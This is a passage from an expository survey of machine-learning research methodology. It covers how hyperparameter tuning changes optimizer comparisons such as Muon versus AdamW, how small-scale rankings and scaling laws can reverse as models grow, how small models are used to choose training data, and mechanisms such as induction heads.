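Qiu and colleagues note that α can be as low as 0.05. At that value, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change in computation about 20 times (1/α) as large. If a poorly chosen learning rate raises the baseline's loss by 2%, the baseline needs roughly 40% more computation to match a competing method that is no better when both are well tuned.

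Large-batch training gave an early example. LARS and LAMB are versions of two older optimizers, SGD with momentum and Adam, that also rescale each layer's update. LARS became the usual choice in a competition to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet as fast as possible, and LAMB's developers had claimed that Adam could not match it with batches of more than 16,384 examples. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) tuned the older methods from scratch. With batches of 32,768 images and the same number of steps, Nesterov momentum, a standard variant, reached the same median accuracy as LARS, 75.97%. Adam outperformed LAMB in training the language model BERT, even with batches of 65,536.

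The ranking of LARS and Nesterov momentum on ImageNet could depend on the shape of the learning-rate warm-up alone. With a linear rise, LARS reached 75.97% accuracy and Nesterov momentum 75.79%. With a quadratic rise, LARS reached 75.69% and Nesterov momentum 75.92%. A researcher who chose the better schedule for one optimizer and reused it for the other would therefore have found the first optimizer more accurate.

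### Eleven optimizers with tuned settings

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first released in 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues applied the same kind of check to language models. They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models at one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

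They tuned each optimizer by coordinate descent, starting near the settings its developers had recommended. They tried a range of values for one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when a full round through the hyperparameters brought no improvement. For AdamW, the search covered eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay, warm-up length and batch size. In one example, changing the warm-up and batch size lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. With α = 0.05, that is worth about 20% of the computation, even though the starting settings already looked reasonable.

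This search took too much compute to repeat for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters, so Wen and colleagues fitted formulas to the best settings of the smaller models and extrapolated them. They also ran a full search for AdamW at the larger size, and the extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

They measured speedup in training data:

speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimizer needs

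Tuning AdamW removed much of the speedup reported for new optimizers. Several earlier papers had used a learning rate of 0.0006 from the GPT-3 recipe for models of about 100 million parameters. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. None of the new optimizers was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned baseline.

Giving every optimizer the same settings does not make a comparison fair either, because their best settings differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Even a tuned baseline can mislead if something else in the experiment is unusual. The original experiments with Sophia, another optimizer, used a tuned learning rate for AdamW, but the software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. Sophia gave no significant speedup in the new tests.

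The largest gains came from optimizers such as Muon, Kron and SOAP, which treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of rescaling each weight separately. These optimizers were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models below 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast, and its average score on ten language tests was no better than AdamW's (66.98% against 67.15%). A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data.

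Some false gains come from comparing optimizers too early in training, because their loss curves can cross several times during learning-rate decay. A different weight decay, for example, can make the loss fall faster at first and then level off sooner. Wen and colleagues therefore compared only models that had completed their planned training.

### Why another benchmark ranked them differently

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also tuned their optimizers extensively, training 2,900 models. But at 720 million parameters, the best optimizers they tested were AdEMAMix and MARS, both modifications of AdamW, rather than Muon or SOAP. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients, and MARS reduces the noise in its updates.

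Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. In their most thorough tuning, Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, so averaging and noise reduction help more. This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS, which in Semenov and colleagues' tests did poorly with the smallest batches, improved as batches grew, and came second at 262,000 tokens.

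Batch size explains less of the difference at 720 million parameters, where Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues suggest tuning as the explanation at that size. Their own 520-million-parameter models worked best with learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. Semenov and colleagues also generally kept the same settings for longer training runs. When they retuned a small model for a longer run, SOAP and a version of Muon narrowed the gap with AdEMAMix. This supports the tuning explanation, but Wen and colleagues call their investigation initial and did not include AdEMAMix in their own benchmark.

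### Muon from speed contests to large models

Muon evens out the averaged gradient, M, of each weight matrix. Like any matrix, M splits into separate directions:

M = UΣVᵀ

U and V hold the directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds their strengths, called singular values. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which has the same directions but a strength of 1 in each. This stops a few strong directions from dominating the update.

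Computing the decomposition exactly at every step would be slow. Muon instead scales M down and applies a matrix polynomial five times. Each application changes every singular value s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

For example, values of 0.5 and 0.01 become about 0.77 and 0.70, so a direction that was 50 times stronger than another is now about 10% stronger.

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) first used their optimizer, *Muon*, to set records in public contests for fast training. It cut the time to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one processor and improved the speed record for matching GPT-2 small by a factor of 1.35. Wen and colleagues later measured a similar speedup, about 1.3 times, on small models. An open contest encourages competitors to improve the existing record, so a new method has to beat a strong baseline. The ImageNet competition was less informative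 about optimizers because its rules limited which ones entrants could use.

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that the original version of Muon lost its advantage over AdamW on larger models with more data. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Muon learned faster than AdamW at first, but some weights kept growing until they could make the 16-bit arithmetic inaccurate. Adding weight decay solved this, and Muon then finished with a lower loss than AdamW.

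They also had to correct the size of the updates. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, UVᵀ has min(A, B) singular values of 1, so the squares of its entries add up to min(A, B). Dividing by the number of entries, AB, gives a typical entry of

1/√max(A, B)

Muon made very small updates to large matrices, so Liu, Su and colleagues multiplied each update to an A × B matrix by 0.2√max(A, B). This made the typical size of an entry in the update 0.2, about the same as with AdamW, and let Muon reuse a learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW. They trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, with this version on 5.7 trillion tokens, and estimated that Muon needed only 52% of AdamW's computation.

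Their company, Moonshot AI, later trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, using MuonClip, a version of Muon that adds a limit on the growth of attention scores. Kimi K2 is unrelated to the K2 Team's models. *Gram Newton-Schulz* also lists GLM-5, from another Chinese developer, as a Muon-trained model. These models show that Muon works at very large scale, but not how much it improves on AdamW, since measuring that would require also training the same model with a well-tuned AdamW.

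### Does Muon's advantage shrink with scale?

Estimates of Muon's speedup over AdamW differ widely even for models of about the same size. One estimate comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several members of the benchmark team.

| Work | Largest models compared | How the larger models got their settings | Muon's speedup |
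|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Su and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | AdamW's learning rate and weight decay | about 2 times |
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Formulas fitted to tuned smaller models | about 1.1 times |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | muP, with weight decay proportional to 1/width | about 1.4 times |
| Wen, Dang and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Tuned learning rate, with the size of the weights fixed | 1.2 to 1.3 times |

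The dispute is largely about weight decay. At each step, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should fall roughly as 1/width for every optimizer they tested. With AdamW this happens under muP because the learning rate of the hidden layers already falls as 1/width. Muon's updates have a fixed strength, so its learning rate can stay constant as the hidden layers widen, and λ has to fall instead.

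When Qiu and colleagues reduced only Muon's weight decay as model width increased, its speedup over AdamW stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they also reduced its learning rate, as one would for AdamW, the speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1 times. When they scaled neither setting, the speedup disappeared even faster. A bad scaling rule can therefore produce a decline that looks like a real effect of model size.

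Something similar may have happened in the original benchmark. Wen, Hall and colleagues retuned AdamW's learning rate, weight decay, warm-up and batch size as models grew, but retuned only the learning rate for Muon. Their searches up to 520 million parameters had shown that keeping Muon's other settings fixed gave a loss within 0.0064 of the best. With α = 0.05, a difference of that size corresponds to about 4% of the computation. The error could also have been larger at 1.2 billion parameters.

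The follow-up explains why weight decay matters so much even without overfitting. In many layers, a later normalization step cancels any change in the overall size of the weights, so only their direction affects the output. Let R be the length of the weight vector and u the length of the optimizer's update before multiplication by η. If updates are at right angles to the weights, one step gives

R²(new) ≈ R² − 2ηλR² + η²u²

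The length stops changing when the last two terms cancel, so R² = ηu²/(2λ). Each step then turns the weights by an angle of about

ηu/R = √(2ηλ)

Weight decay thus helps determine how fast the direction changes, so a poor value has much the same effect as a poor learning rate. This simple version ignores correlations between successive updates, but the angle also depends mainly on ηλ in the follow-up's fuller analysis.

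Wen, Dang and colleagues therefore removed this indirect control. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the lengths of both the weights and the update, so the learning rate sets the angle directly. With Hyperball, Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters was 20% to 30% instead of about 10%, and it grew with longer training. Across a wide range of widths and depths, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 for ordinary weight decay.

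Given these results, much of the decline to 1.1 times probably came from the settings rather than from Muon itself. The evidence above 1.4 billion parameters is weaker. Muon with Hyperball finished 0.04 below AdamW's loss in an eight-billion-parameter model, but Wen, Dang and colleagues chose the settings of both runs by hand. Fixing weight lengths can also help AdamW. In a public contest based on a small GPT-2 model, AdamW needed 5,625 steps to reach a loss of 3.279. Adam with Hyperball reached a lower loss in 4,875 steps, and tuned Muon needed 3,325 steps to match AdamW's result. Adam with Hyperball therefore closed part of the gap between Muon and the usual baseline.

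### Larger models, larger batches and training time

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers at a scale closer to frontier training. They trained models at NVIDIA with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active per token, on one to three trillion tokens. In a 30-billion-parameter model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW when both used batches of 25 million tokens. Muon averaged 82.5% in mathematics against AdamW's 79.7%, and their coding averages were almost identical. In the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's but still reached a lower loss. Its coding average was 4.5 percentage points higher, but its mathematics average was 3.3 points lower.

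Muon's advantage grew with batch size. Muon and a modified SOAP stayed efficient with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW became less stable and gained less from each token. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, a 2025 report from Essential AI, also found that Muon used data more efficiently than AdamW at large batch sizes. These results suggest that small experiments with small batches understate Muon's value. Qiu and colleagues used only about 120,000 tokens per batch, so they regard their speedup as a lower bound.

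In the NVIDIA comparison, however, Khona and colleagues did not tune each optimizer separately. They matched the size of the updates and used the same learning rates. At the original batch size this probably favoured AdamW, since the settings came from an existing AdamW recipe. For larger batches they raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size and did not tune ε, a small constant in Adam's denominator. Some of AdamW's decline may therefore come from its settings. Settings also contributed to Adam's poor results when LAMB's developers concluded that it could not handle large batches.

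SOAP, which applies Adam in coordinates aligned with the main directions of the gradients, needed changes before it worked at this scale. The standard version updates those coordinates only every few steps. This caused temporary loss spikes in a 621-million-parameter model and made training diverge in an eight-billion-parameter model. Updating the coordinates at every step, with the current gradient included, solved the problem.

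The comparison also depends on whether the methods get equal data or equal training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 candidate settings each for AdamW and Muon on four small tasks. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, AdamW was slightly better on the two language models, which had 18 million and 34 million parameters. On those models, optimizer steps took more than half of Muon's training time and about 9% of AdamW's.

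That disadvantage should not carry over directly to large runs. Muon's matrix calculation takes the same amount of compute however many tokens are in a batch, so it makes up a smaller share of each step when batches are larger than the 4,096 tokens Akhtar and colleagues used. Wen, Hall and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation can keep the overhead per step below 10%.

Akhtar and colleagues also measured the effect of limited tuning by picking settings at random from the 23 candidates and comparing them with the best candidate. With a single pick, Muon's average loss over training was 13.7% worse on average, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With ten picks, the gaps were 0.7% and 0.1%. Too little tuning can therefore hide a real gain as well as create a false one.

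### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Tuning also changed the interpretation of a well-known finding about network structure. In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone, can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket.

Frankle and Carbin looked for "winning tickets", small subnetworks that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. They trained the full network, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained what remained, usually repeating the process several times. In small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found winning tickets with less than 10% to 20% of the original weights. The same subnetworks did worse with new random starting values, which suggested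 that the original values mattered too.

The first doubts concerned the learning rate. In deeper image networks, Frankle and Carbin had needed a low learning rate or a gradual warm-up to find winning tickets. Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that, at the best learning rate, the original starting weights had no advantage over random ones. The original weights had seemed to help only at a low learning rate, which also made the ordinary networks worse.

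Also in 2019, Trevor Gale, Erich Elsen and Sara Hooker tested larger networks, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a transformer on translation. Subnetworks trained from the beginning were less accurate than networks pruned gradually during training.

Frankle and colleagues then reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, between 0.1% and 7% of the way through, instead of to their starting values. With this change, a ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights removed could match the full network on ImageNet. This is a weaker claim, because the full network has to train briefly before the smaller one can replace it.

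Jeffares and van der Schaar consider the original hypothesis well supported as a claim that such subnetworks exist. The experiments on larger networks more strongly support the version that starts from early-training weights. Neither version has led to a practical method for training small networks from the start, because researchers still can't reliably identify a winning ticket without first training the full network. Even if they could, current hardware might not run a network with scattered missing weights much faster. The idea that a small share of the weights accounts for most of a network's performance has been more useful after training, where it has influenced methods for compressing networks and for fine-tuning only some of their parameters.

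## Why do small-scale rankings reverse as models grow?

Even a fair comparison of two well-tuned methods can give the wrong ranking for a larger model. Xiao calls a reversal a scaling-law crossover when the method that is better below some scale is worse above it. Some crossovers come from a poor rule for adjusting settings as the model grows, and others from real differences in how small and large models respond to their data. One costly early crossover led several companies to build language models too large for the amount of training text.

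### The condition for a reversal

Suppose method B has a lower loss than method A in a small model, by a margin m. In a larger model both losses fall, A's by g_A and B's by g_B. The ranking reverses if

g_A − g_B > m

In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) use an equivalent condition to explain why more careful tests at one size cannot rule out a reversal. Repeating the small experiment improves the estimate of m but provides no information about g_A − g_B.

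The best number of times to repeat scarce text can change with model size. In one experiment, researchers mixed 100 million tokens from Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical and scientific writing, with web text so that the scarce text always made up 80% of training. In a model with 50 million parameters, 16 passes over the scarce text gave a lower loss than eight. Eight passes, which took half as much training, gave a loss 0.10 lower at 80 million parameters and 0.52 lower at 520 million. At the largest size, eight passes gave the lower loss in all 12 paired comparisons.

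This fits Lovelace and colleagues' scaling law for repeated data, in which the penalty for extra passes grows with model size.

### Crossovers caused by scaling rules

Xiao found three crossovers in language-model pretraining. In the simplest, he trained six-layer models with widths n from 128 to 6,144 and compared a constant learning rate of 2/1024 with one of 2/n. Up to a width of 1,024, the two gave almost the same loss. Beyond that, 2/n gave a lower loss, and the gap kept growing with width. At the largest width, the constant learning rate was six times the scaled one.

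At a width of 3,072, the loss spiked early in training with the constant rate. QK-norm, an extra normalization step inside attention, removed the spikes and lowered the loss, but 2/n still gave better results than the constant rate, with or without it. So the spikes didn't fully explain the constant rate's worse results, although it would have been easy to conclude that they did.

Xiao found another crossover with muP. He tuned the learning rate and weight decay at a width of 512, then kept weight decay constant as the width n grew, as the muP papers advise. He compared this with a learning rate of 2/n and a weight decay that also fell as 1/n. The muP version was better in small models and worse in large ones.

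The likely reason is that muP's theory assumes a fixed number of training steps, while Xiao trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter. With a fixed number of layers, the parameter count and the length of training both grow roughly as the square of the width n. Weight decay that removes a fraction λ of each weight per step would, acting alone, multiply the weights by about e^(−λT) over T steps. Doubling the width quadruples λT if λ is constant, but only doubles it if λ falls as 1/n. The wide models' weights did become much smaller with constant decay. The two versions also used different learning rates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of weight decay, but the result fits Qiu and colleagues' 1/width rule.

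The remaining crossover has no known cause. Xiao made three changes to a standard model: a gated activation function with wider middle layers, four times the weight decay, and gradient normalization, which divides the gradients by their root mean square before AdamW uses them. In small models, the changes lowered the loss and made it less sensitive to the learning rate. When he increased width and depth together, the advantage reversed at 200 to 300 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or about 1.4 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Gradient normalization may harm large models, or it may need a different learning-rate rule from the one he found for the standard model.

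Xiao expects scaling curves to cross often. Developers must choose how width, depth, training data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay change as computation grows. Each published curve reflects one set of these choices, and unless that set is optimal at every scale, another set can produce a curve that crosses it.

### Forecasting where two curves cross

Crossovers would be less of a problem if small runs could predict where they occur, but they did not in Xiao's test of the gradient-normalization example. For each version of the model, he fitted a power law plus a constant to five runs of up to 40 exaflops. The fitted curves crossed at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops, more than ten times the true value of 200 to 300. The modified model departed from its predicted curve at about 300 exaflops, less than ten times the computation of the largest run in the fit.

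Such large errors are possible because the curves are nearly parallel. Suppose two losses fall as C^(−0.050) and C^(−0.055), where C is computation. Their ratio changes only as C^(0.005), so C must grow about sevenfold to change the ratio by 1%. A 1% error in either loss would therefore move the predicted crossing about sevenfold.

A fitted law can also predict a crossover that experiments do not confirm. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) fits a law to models trained in two stages. The law predicts that a model with a shorter first stage will overtake one with a longer first stage if the second stage is long enough. The experiments gave no clear evidence of this, partly because the results were too noisy.

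More runs would reduce sampling error, but extrapolation magnifies whatever error is left. Lourie and colleagues fitted several scaling laws to independent samples of 128 runs each, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws gave similar predictions near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, mostly because their estimates of the irreducible loss E differed.

A scaling curve fitted to small models can also have the wrong shape. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, split the loss of 32 language models into three parts and found that only one, which they call error-entropy, followed a power law. That part makes up most of the loss in small models, so their total loss appears to follow a power law too. In large models its share is smaller, and the total loss falls more slowly than an extrapolation from small models would predict.

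Long extrapolations have succeeded. Xiao cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which describes accurate predictions from runs that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4, though OpenAI did not explain in detail how it made them. Predicting one model's loss is also easier than deciding which of two similar models will be better.

### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about small experiments. Other researchers had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters. Lourie's team found them in models with as few as 4 million, provided the search for good hyperparameters was thorough enough. They fitted laws after trying different numbers of random settings at each scale:

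| Settings tried at each scale | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | None visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need so much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one such setting 28% of the time in the smaller model and 73% of the time in the larger one.

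Being within 0.1 bits per character is also a loose standard. At about four characters per token, it is a loss difference of nearly 0.3 nats per token, far more than the gap between most competing methods. This helps explain why 64 tries still gave a poor scaling law, even though they would almost always find a setting that met the standard.

The number of hyperparameters that matter near the optimum, γ, also shrinks as models grow, eventually to about one. The expected error after M random tries falls roughly as M^(−2/γ), so quadrupling the number of tries halves the error when γ = 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth when γ = 1.

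Too little tuning tends to raise the measured loss most in the smallest models. This makes the scaling curve look steeper than it is, so a method can seem to benefit more from scale than it does. Tuning the small models more thoroughly takes little computation compared with large runs. If training data grows in proportion to model size, training one model with a billion parameters uses as much computation as training about 65,000 models with 4 million parameters each.

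Other choices improved the law but were not essential. Decaying the learning rate reduced the squared prediction error by 98%, and tuning separately for each amount of data halved it. However, the largest model tested had only 268 million parameters, so these experiments do not show how well such laws predict frontier models.

### Tuning at one size and rules for changing size

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues studied how hard it is to find good settings at a given model size, searching separately at each size. Xiao studied what happens when developers choose a large model's settings by a rule.

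Tuning at several widths could have prevented the learning-rate crossover, because it would have revealed that the best learning rate was falling as width increased. More tuning at a width of 1,024 would not have helped, because the two rules give the same learning rate there and no experiment at that width can distinguish them.

The findings seem to conflict more for large models. Lourie and colleagues argue that scaling up is the easy part because large models tolerate a wider range of settings, but in Xiao's experiments, using the wrong rule did more harm as models grew. Both can be true, because a wrong rule moves the settings further from their best values with every increase in width, and this can outweigh the model's greater tolerance. The gradient-normalization crossover occurred in models about five times larger than any that Lourie's team trained, so their experiments could not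 have revealed a similar one.

A formula can have the right form but the wrong constants outside the range of model sizes it was fitted to. Step Law, which was fitted to models with 59 million to one billion parameters, predicts the best learning rate and batch size from the number of parameters and training tokens. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters. Power laws still described the best settings, but with different constants, and the original formula gave learning rates that were typically four times too high. Some of the difference may come from the data, since the small models trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens.

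### Kaplan's scaling law and Chinchilla

The best-known wrong rule concerned how to divide computation between model size and data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that the best number of parameters N and training tokens D grow with computation C as

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much data. Developers followed this approach when they trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) on only about 300 billion tokens each, fewer than two per parameter.

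Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. Their three methods of analysis all gave exponents close to 0.5 for both model size (N) and data (D), so each should grow about 3.2 times when computation grows tenfold. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, Kaplan's rule leads to a model about five times larger than theirs does.

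Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test the new rule directly. It used as much computation as Gopher but performed better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

Hoffmann's team suspected the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so a model evaluated after a short run had not yet benefited from learning-rate decay. To check this, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's method on two collections of web text and corrected one problem at a time:

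| Method, with each correction added in turn | Exponent of N, RefinedWeb | Exponent of N, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the final layer's computation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had first obtained 0.88, then adjusted for using the same batch size throughout.

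Learning-rate decay mattered little, but the other three problems distorted the results most in small models. The final layer converts the network's features into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The learning-rate warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, at least as long as the best complete training run for some small models. With batches of half a million tokens, the smallest models trained for only a few hundred steps.

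Most of these corrections lowered the loss substantially at small scales but only slightly at larger ones, as one would expect if small models are more sensitive to their settings, which is what Lourie and colleagues found. Using the same settings at every size can put the small models at a disadvantage and change the slope of the scaling law.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more of the blame on how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The count left out the embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent tokens and their positions. If a model keeps the same proportions as it grows, the parameters in its layers increase as the cube of the width, while the embeddings increase only in proportion to the width. The total is therefore

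N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. Fitting this to the Chinchilla models gives ω ≈ 47,000. Embeddings make up about half of a model when N is 10 million but only about 5% when N is a billion.

Pearce and Song then used Chinchilla's loss formula to simulate training runs for models in Kaplan's size range. When they left embeddings out of the parameter count, the exponent of N was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. An analysis of small models can therefore produce Kaplan's rule even if Chinchilla's is correct.

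Both explanations involve the layers tied to the vocabulary, but they differ on how much the optimizer settings mattered. Porian and colleagues changed those settings in a close reproduction of the original experiments, which is stronger evidence that the settings contributed.

Later work has supported growing model size and data at the same rate, but the best ratio between them is less universal. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites several replications, one of which found that higher-quality data lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

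### Choosing training data with small models

Developers also use small models to choose training data. Lourie and colleagues compare candidates by pretraining loss, so they limit their method to changes in the model. Models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities only when they are trained on the same data.

Small models are still useful for ranking datasets. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, on 25 text datasets and compared every pair of datasets by the models' average score on ten benchmarks. The ranking at 150 million parameters agreed with the ranking at one billion for about 80% of the 300 pairs, while guessing would give 50%. The smaller models used about 2% of the computation, but relying on them would still mean choosing the wrong dataset in around 60 pairs.

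Eight methods of fitting a scaling law to each dataset used results from several model sizes to predict the winner. None did better than a ranking at one size with the same computation. The choice of benchmark mattered more. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave reliable rankings with very small models, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was hardly useful before the full-size runs. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer made several benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the full-size computation.

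*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) that this is the wrong comparison, because developers tune the large model's training settings to the data they choose. In one experiment, they trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web collection called DCLM and on a version with more repeated text removed. The original collection gave better results at one common learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better at a slightly higher rate.

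A single gradient step shows how this can happen. If g is the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation data and H the Hessian of the validation loss, then a step with learning rate η lowers the validation loss by about

η(g_val · g) − ½η²(gᵀHg)

The η term, where η is the learning rate, measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction, and the η² term measures how much curvature reduces the improvement from the step. Suppose a step on dataset A lowers the loss by η − 200η² and a step on dataset B lowers it by 0.9η − 100η². Dataset A is better at learning rates below 0.001, and B is better above that.

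Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small model with a tiny learning rate, 10 to 100 times below normal, so that the curvature term hardly matters. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large models separately for each. With normal learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, but with tiny ones it was above 0.92 for all three types of small model.

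They also proved that wide random-feature models preserve the ranking, but these models have fixed features, so the proof does not cover networks that learn features. The experiments are better evidence, although they stop at one billion parameters and use each example only once. Rankings made with a tiny learning rate may also fail to reflect data whose value changes later in training, such as the mathematics text that saturated in the K2 Team's work.

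*Small-to-Large Generalization* finds that changes in training data usually affect the predictions of small and large models in similar ways, even when the small model does no better than chance. For some datasets, however, the effects on small and large models are much less correlated.

### Loss, benchmark scores and shortlists

Predicting a large model's benchmark score is harder than ranking two datasets. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

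The choice of validation text could reverse a comparison between datasets. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama dataset looked better than C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Some irregular results may come from the experiments rather than the tasks. BoolQ showed no trend in one set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend appeared in a set with a wider range.

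When forecasts are this uncertain, carrying several candidates forward can be safer than picking one winner. Wang and Kanamori tried this when choosing how many times to repeat a scarce dataset in training, testing seven options on each of two datasets, medical papers and court decisions. They trained models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, estimated how each option's disadvantage changed with model size, and kept the three most promising. For both datasets, the shortlist included the best of the seven at 200 million and 520 million parameters.

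Reusing the best option from the 80-million-parameter model would have raised the loss at 520 million parameters by 0.85 on the medical papers and 2.49 on the court decisions. Keeping that model's top three options would have been better, but the loss would still have been 0.21 and 0.66 higher than with the shortlist. The shortlist method, including its small runs, would use about a third of the computation needed to test all seven options at 520 million parameters. However, the 520-million-parameter model is only 6.5 times the size of the largest model used to make the shortlist, a much smaller jump than from a typical proxy to a frontier model.

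## Which mechanisms found in tiny networks have been found in large language models?

Researchers have found three mechanisms from toy networks in language models with billions of parameters: a circuit that copies repeated text, a way of storing many features in few dimensions, and a periodic code for numbers. Each explains less of what the large models do than it explained in the toy. Mechanisms can still transfer more reliably than rankings and numerical predictions, which often fail because they depend on details that change with scale. A large network may use the same algorithm as a small one even if it learns the algorithm at a different speed.

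### Induction heads, a circuit for continuing a pattern

Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads, which move information between tokens. At each position, a head forms a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at every earlier position. It then copies information from the positions whose keys match best.

In 2021, researchers at the AI company Anthropic took apart transformers with only two attention layers and found pairs of heads that continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, and later A appears again:

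1. A head in an earlier layer copies the identity of each token to the position after it. The vector at B now includes the information that A came before it.
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions preceded by A, so it attends to B.
3. The later head copies the identity of B to the current position, which raises the probability that the model predicts B next.

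The later head is called an induction head. It works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training. The circuit normally needs at least two layers, because the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output.

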